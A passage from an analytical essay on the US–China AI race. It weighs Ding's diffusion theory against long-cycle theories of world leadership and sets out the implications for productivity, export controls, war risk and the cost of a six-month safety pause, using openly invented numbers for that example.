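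Both countries are also expanding AI education. More than 500 Chinese universities now offer AI degrees, up from 35 in 2019, and Beijing has required its schools to teach at least eight hours of AI a year since September 2025. These programmes may eventually make Ding's count of 29 universities obsolete, depending on their quality. In the United States, a presidential order of April 2025 promoted AI teaching in schools. Demand for AI skills there is also spreading beyond technology companies. The share of manufacturing job advertisements that mention them rose from 3.4 percent in 2024 to 4.7 percent in 2025.

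China installed 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, about nine times as many as the United States. But China has roughly eight or nine times as many factory workers, so the two countries are adding robots at a similar rate per worker. Matching the American rate is a good result for a much poorer country, and it weakens Ding's claim that Chinese firms are slow to adopt robots. It is weaker evidence about AI, because many industrial robots repeat programmed movements and need no AI.

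In an interview for Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race* (2025), more than a year after his book came out, Ding still argued that the AI race depends less on innovation than on implementation. The recent data are compatible with that view but give less support to his judgement about which country is better at implementation, and the American advantage now looks modest.

### Is productivity rising?

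American labour productivity grew by 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double its average over the previous decade. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson takes this as a sign that AI has begun to raise productivity. He describes a "J-curve", in which firms first bear the cost of reorganising and see the gains later, much as happened with electric motors.

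Other economists are more cautious. Carollo and colleagues think the recent pickup mostly predates generative AI, and that AI's effect on productivity has been small so far. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, separates the use of AI from the boom in building data centres. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), he ran the Federal Reserve's economic model with and without that boom. He found that construction had raised American GDP by only about 0.3 percent, because most of the equipment is imported. Construction and the rise in share prices together had raised it by about 0.6 percent. Both effects come from extra spending, so they could reverse if share prices fell. He left out productivity, calling the signs of a gain "debatable and not large".

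In July, Furman told the Chinese reporter 冯 (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗*, that AI might have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. He thought only about a tenth of firms had learned to get large gains from it. In the same article, Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, found that total factor productivity, the measure Ding uses, did not account for the labour productivity gains of 2024 and 2025, and that it had fallen in 2026. This is a serious objection to the optimistic reading, because output per worker can rise when firms merely buy more equipment.

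Studies of particular jobs find larger effects. For example, customer support agents with an AI assistant resolved 14 to 15 percent more issues an hour. Across 12,000 European firms, adopting AI raised labour productivity by about 4 percent, and by more in firms that also spent on training. Ding would expect the training result, although it concerns firms rather than countries.

Small national gains four years after ChatGPT came out fit Ding's theory that the benefits arrive late. But gains would also be small if AI never mattered much to productivity, so they are weak evidence for his theory. Most of these studies also leave out China, so they cannot test what his theory says about which great power pulls ahead.

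### When the technology crosses borders

In both theories, a country's technology is largely its own, at least for a while. But AI models spread between the United States and China within months, in both directions.

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. These models handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (IANS, 2026), an account of the House chairmen's report. Another Qwen model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. The delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. The chairmen found that American companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

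It is hard to tell how common this is. Carollo and colleagues cite spending data from the payments company Ramp in which under 6 percent of businesses used the platforms associated with open models, Chinese or otherwise. But Airbnb and DoorDash paid the Chinese developers nothing, so such data can easily miss companies like them. Open models are also gaining share quickly on platforms that serve heavy users of AI. The true figure is probably higher than 6 percent, but two examples are too few to estimate how much higher.

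This trade undermines the leading-sector theory more than it undermines Ding's. Free Chinese models reduce what American developers can charge, but they bring China little revenue, and the House Homeland Security Committee report describes the leading Chinese developers as making heavy losses with state support. For Ding, an American company that works better with a Chinese model still adds to American productivity, just as American factories once gained from European inventions. The chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, citing security risks. *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that industry experts called the investigation political and warned that it would raise American companies' costs. The experts have an obvious interest in saying so, but on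 Ding's theory the cost is real, and the security benefit would have to justify it.

The advantage may not last, because a supplier can change its terms. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Companies could keep running the models they have already downloaded, but they would miss later improvements. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system would take six months. That would be inconvenient, but far less disruptive than replacing a country's telephone network, the parallel the chairmen draw with Huawei.

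Technology also moves from the United States to China through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The chairmen cite federal findings that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to collect outputs from American models on a large scale. They conclude that much of China's apparent progress depends on distillation. The findings support the charge that distillation occurred, but estimating how far behind Chinese models would be without it is much harder, since their developers also do capable research.

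If distillation does explain much of China's progress, the narrow gap between American and Chinese models is a poor guide to each country's ability to innovate. A developer that relies on distillation needs a stronger model to copy, and could fall behind if American companies stopped selling access to their best models. In Ding's theory, however, a model's origin matters less than whether firms can use it, so a country that copies models quickly and adopts them widely could still gain more than the country that invented them.

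## Arguments that AI will decide world leadership, and what they mean for safety

Influential people in Washington already treat AI as the technology that will decide which country leads the world. Most of them reason much as Modelski and Thompson did, without relying on their work. A newer argument, based little on history, is that AI can help improve itself, so a small lead might quickly grow into a decisive one. The implications of these arguments for safety depend largely on how fast a lead in AI turns into power.

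### AI as the next leading sector

In *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?*, published in The National Interest, the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison expected AI to change commerce and national security over two decades as much as semiconductors, computers and the web had in the previous quarter-century. He warned that China might overtake the United States in applying AI within ten years. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, co-wrote a 2020 version. Both were concerned with the use of AI, so their view was closer to Ding's than the word "supremacy" suggests.

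SCSP, a research group that Schmidt founded, is more optimistic. It holds that American firms are leading the AI revolution and that their lead brings the United States very large long-run benefits. Modelski and Thompson drew the same inference from cotton and steel, but Ding's cases of Germany and Japan give reason to doubt it.

*AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, by the consultancy American Global Strategies, goes further, arguing that past industrial revolutions changed or confirmed who held hegemonic influence, and that the Chinese Communist Party expects to supplant the United States if it wins this one. Like Ding, it describes AI as a general-purpose technology that can be used in every industry. But it says the United States has only years to secure its position, whereas Ding's historical cases took decades.

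Chinese leaders' own statements show that Beijing wants to lead the AI industry, but not that it expects AI to bring world leadership. In 2017 the State Council set a goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in 2018 that AI was a strategic technology leading a new industrial transformation. Ding told Stanford HAI that the US and Chinese governments had both taken the wrong lessons from earlier industrial revolutions and worried too much about breakthroughs.

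### AI's place in the sequence of waves

In Modelski and Thompson's 1996 list, the information-technology wave's high growth lasts until 2030. In *Kondratieff (K-) Waves in the Modern World System*, Modelski later put the start of the next wave, the twentieth, at about 2030, though he admitted that the date was arbitrary. He expected the wave to complete a "wired world" and to move energy production away from fossil fuels, but he did not mention AI.

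Which wave AI belongs to matters because Modelski held that the home of each odd-numbered wave has indicated the next leader. The nineteenth wave began in places such as Silicon Valley and Seattle. If AI is part of that wave, it strengthens the American claim to a second term of leadership, as Britain had. If AI starts the twentieth wave, its role is smaller, because even-numbered waves reach high growth only after the contest for leadership is over. Anyone using this theory to argue that AI will decide the succession therefore has to treat AI as a late stage of the computer age, but most people who make the argument describe AI as a new revolution.

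AI's growth does not closely match either the end of one of Modelski's waves or the start of the next. He expected a wave to end with slower growth, falling profits and severe competition, and the next one to build up slowly. Developers of AI models face severe competition, but worldwide private investment in AI more than doubled in 2025.

Modelski thought the United States was the favourite to host the twentieth wave. He saw China as its rival, partly because China was building a lead in clean energy. Thompson was more cautious, noting in *Revising a Long-term Perspective on Kondratieff Phenomena* that a third American wave would not guarantee a fourth. He also thought new technology needs cheap energy, which may favour China. Data centres need a great deal of electricity, and American Global Strategies describes the American supply as already "dangerously constrained".

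### Could a short lead compound?

Unlike electric motors, AI may be able to design better versions of itself and plan how firms use it. If it speeds up AI research, the country with the best system will get the next one sooner. If it can also do the engineering that firms need, adoption may speed up too, as Wei and Solingen suggested.

*The Logic of Strategic Assets* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) offers useful terms for this disagreement. Some technologies, such as aircraft engines, have a "cumulative" logic, meaning early movers gain advantages that later entrants struggle to overcome. Others, such as electricity, have an "infrastructure" logic, meaning their benefits spread across the whole economy. Ding's book treats AI mainly as infrastructure, but if the compounding argument is right, AI is cumulative as well.

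Better ideas do not guarantee faster progress, because research also needs chips and time to run experiments. Training has also become much more expensive. Timcke's *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation* cites estimates of about $5 million for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 and about $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023. If costs keep rising like that, a country will need money and computing power as well as a better model to extend its lead.

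A lead that compounds within a few years is also hard to reconcile with a timetable based on the history of electricity. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe suggested that AI's main military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s if AI followed electricity's course. They wrote in 2021, before AI could do much research or engineering.

However, a lack of skilled people was only one cause of past delays. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to adopt it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship. AI may shorten the technical part of adoption but leave disputes over authority, jobs and legal responsibility much as they were.

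A lead must also stay with the country that has it. This is difficult because developers in the United States and China quickly copy each other's models, though a company could use its best model for its own research without giving rivals access to it. A compounding lead is therefore most plausible inside a company that releases little, and it could grow for some time before it appeared in any national statistics.

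### The investment boom as a sign of decline

Some scholars read the American AI boom in the opposite way. Timcke relies on the sociologist Giovanni Arrighi rather than Modelski. Arrighi argued that a leading power first grows through production and trade, and that its investors move into finance when profits there fall. He took this move as a sign that the power's leadership was in its "autumn". British investors, for example, turned from textiles, iron and machinery towards foreign lending as German and American competition grew. London remained the world's financial centre even after Britain lost its industrial lead.

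Timcke sees a similar pattern in AI companies that lose money while their valuations rise. In 2025 investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion, or 25 times its annual revenue. Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to about $965 billion in mid-2026. But Anthropic's revenue also grew fast, reaching a rate of $47 billion a year by then. That growth weakens the claim that demand is too small to support the industry, though it doesn't prove that the company is worth its price.

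The comparison with Britain is also flawed because British investors were moving money away from industry at home, while much of the American money is going into data centres in the United States. Timcke grants that the boom combines productive investment with speculation, but rising powers have speculative booms too. Many British investors lost money on railways in the 1840s, when Britain's lead was near its height, but the country kept the railways. High valuations are therefore poor evidence of decline, although a crash could seriously damage the American economy.

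The case for American decline does not depend on AI. In *The Rise and Decline of U.S. Hegemony In Evolutionary Perspective*, the sociologists Chase-Dunn and Zhai (2025) use long-run shares of economic and military power to describe a slow decline. They add that major wars are most likely in the periods of rivalry that separate one hegemony from the next.

### The danger of war

Modelski published a timetable in 1995 in which the next deciding phase runs from 2026 to 2050. All five earlier deciding phases were global wars. Even if the pattern is real, the exact start year means little, because the earlier phases began anywhere from 86 to 122 years apart. The timetable starts the next phase 112 years after the last one, which began in 1914.

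Modelski did not think another global war was inevitable, and his table labels the coming phase "global war substitute". He expected international organisations to take over the leader's role gradually, though a full federal framework might take another century. They would need ways of making collective decisions, their own tax revenue, limited military forces and the support of a community of democracies. The United States and China do not both belong to such a community, so his reasons for optimism apply least to their rivalry, which now matters most. Nuclear weapons may do more than such organisations to prevent a war between them.

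Mandle (2025), in *Modelski’s Long Cycle Revisited*, tested whether the present resembles the years before 1914. The study used linear regression to compare trends for the United States and China since 2000 with those for Britain and Germany from 1885 to 1914. It covered four measures: an index of national capabilities, naval tonnage, overall military power, and military spending per soldier. The first three are shares of the world total:

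| Measure | Britain, 1885–1914 | Germany, 1885–1914 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National capabilities | 21.6% to 13.8% | 11.4% to 15.8% | 15.3% to 13.3% (2002–16) | 15.4% to 23.1% (2002–16) |
| Naval tonnage | 29.9% to 31.8% | 5.7% to 13.7% | 44.6% to 40.8% (2010–20) | 4.8% to 9.5% (2000–20) |
| Overall military power | 18.4% to 20.0% | 5.7% to 12.6% | 21.3% to 19.6% (2000–22) | 5.5% to 7.6% (2000–22) |

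Mandle concludes that the two challengers rose in similar ways but the two leaders did not decline in similar ways. Britain's naval share rose slightly before the war, while the American share has fallen. Neither leader had a statistically significant change in overall military power. Between 2000 and 2016, American spending per soldier roughly doubled to about $438,000, and China's quadrupled to about $62,000.

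Germany and China were less alike as challengers than Mandle suggests. Their shares of naval tonnage grew at nearly the same pace, about a quarter of a percentage point a year. But Germany's share of overall military power grew more than twice as fast as China's, while its share of national capabilities grew less than a third as fast. The capabilities index is also a weak guide to modern power, because it counts population and steel production and puts China ahead of the United States as early as 1995.

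None of the data measures AI, and the series end between 2016 and 2022. But China still has far to go by Modelski's own naval standard. If the trends continued, the United States would have 36.6 percent of world naval tonnage in 2040 and China 14.2 percent, although China's shipbuilding could narrow the gap faster.

Mandle's remarks about motives may matter more than the trends. German leaders risked war partly because they feared that Russia would soon overtake them. China may be able to keep rising within the present order, which would put the pressure to act on the United States. Mandle also worries that Americans who overestimate China's strength will support policies that make war more likely. AI could make such mistakes easier because governments cannot count a rival's unreleased models the way they can count battleships.

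### What a six-month safety delay would cost

An example with invented numbers shows why the speed of the gains matters so much for safety. Suppose two countries start level and one pauses for six months to test its systems.

In the compounding case, each country's AI research capability starts at 1. Because AI speeds up research, the first four doublings take 12, 9, 6 and 3 months. In the slow case, AI raises national output by 30 percent in equal steps over 30 years.

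| Invented example | Country that does not pause | Country that pauses for six months |
|---|---|---|
| Compounding: capability after 12 months | 2 | 1.4 |
| Compounding: capability after 30 months | 16 | 5.7 |
| Slow adoption: gain in output after 5 years | 5% | 4.5% |
| Slow adoption: gain in output after 30 years | 30% | 29.5% |

In the compounding case, the country that never paused is 1.4 times as capable as the one that did after a year, and 2.8 times as capable after two and a half years. The ratio rises because growth speeds up. If every doubling took 12 months, the ratio would stay at 1.4.

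In the slow case, the cautious country is never more than half a percentage point behind, and it catches up six months after its rival finishes. Leaving aside other growth, it loses a total of 15 percent of one year's output. But if careful testing made firms more willing to use AI, so that adoption took 28 years instead of 30, the cautious country would overtake its rival after seven and a half years.

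The compounding argument assumes that the country that pauses cannot copy its rival, and that the pause stops research. A company that delays a public release can usually keep using the model for its own work, so it loses sales but little of its research lead. Restricting the model's use inside the company would reduce that lead much more. So if the compounding argument is right, the strongest pressure will be to weaken safeguards inside the laboratories, where outsiders see least. A mistake there would also be more serious, because a flawed model would be helping to build its successors.

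### Export controls, cooperation and testing

The compounding argument is the best case for export controls on advanced chips. If a year's lead could become permanent, slowing a rival by a year would be very valuable, and some of that time could go to safety testing. But if the gains take decades, a shortage of the best chips matters less than whether ordinary firms can get enough computing power.

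Controls work best when there are few suppliers and no substitutes. Ding and Dafoe give the example of nitrates, which Germany needed for explosives and could not import from Chile during the British blockade in the First World War. But German chemists had learned to make nitrogen compounds from the air, and Germany kept fighting for four years. Timcke notes that Britain's earlier attempts to stop exports of industrial technology did not prevent American industrialisation. Controls can delay a rival, but they also give it a reason to develop its own supply.

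People who think AI will decide world leadership can still disagree about controls. American Global Strategies wants controls only at a few critical points. It thinks the United States must win customers around the world and that broad restrictions will help Chinese suppliers. Ding and Dafoe add that controls often hamper innovation in the country that imposes them.

Cooperation is harder if both governments expect a single early winner, since each will see the other's progress as its own loss. If Ding is right, they have more time to negotiate, though they still compete over productivity. In either case, they should be able to share some safety work. Ding and Dafoe consider a technology less strategic when its benefits spread easily to rivals, as with basic medical research. Methods for detecting dangerous behaviour in AI systems could be less strategic in the same way, because an accident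 in one country may harm the other. Details that also reveal how to build a stronger model would be harder to share.

The belief that the race will be short also affects domestic rules. American Global Strategies warns about China and calls for light regulation, arguing that compliance costs slow companies down. If Ding is right about the timing, light regulation gives up some safety for little gain, because months of testing would hardly change the outcome.

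Ding's theory does not remove the pressure, however, because a contest over adoption can lead companies to put unreliable systems into hospitals, power grids and government offices. American Global Strategies already wants American AI adopted as fast as possible, and China's "AI Plus" plan has numerical targets that officials may try to meet before the systems are ready. Companies have a commercial reason to avoid failures their customers will notice, but much less reason to prevent harm to anyone else.

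Military uses may also arrive well before the economic gains. Ding and Dafoe contrast electricity, which changed armed forces slowly, with the submarine. The US Navy introduced the first modern submarine in 1900, and by 1913 all the leading navies had substantial submarine fleets. Russia was far behind Britain in military electrical equipment but came much closer to matching it in submarines, because submarines required a narrower set of skills.

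AI for cyberattacks may be more like the submarine, since a small team can use it without reorganising an army or an economy. The five-month lag between American and Chinese models in building attack tools suggests that the advantage may be brief, but a government that expects to lose it has a reason to use it early. Developers therefore need to test for these abilities before release, even if AI takes thirty years to change the economy.
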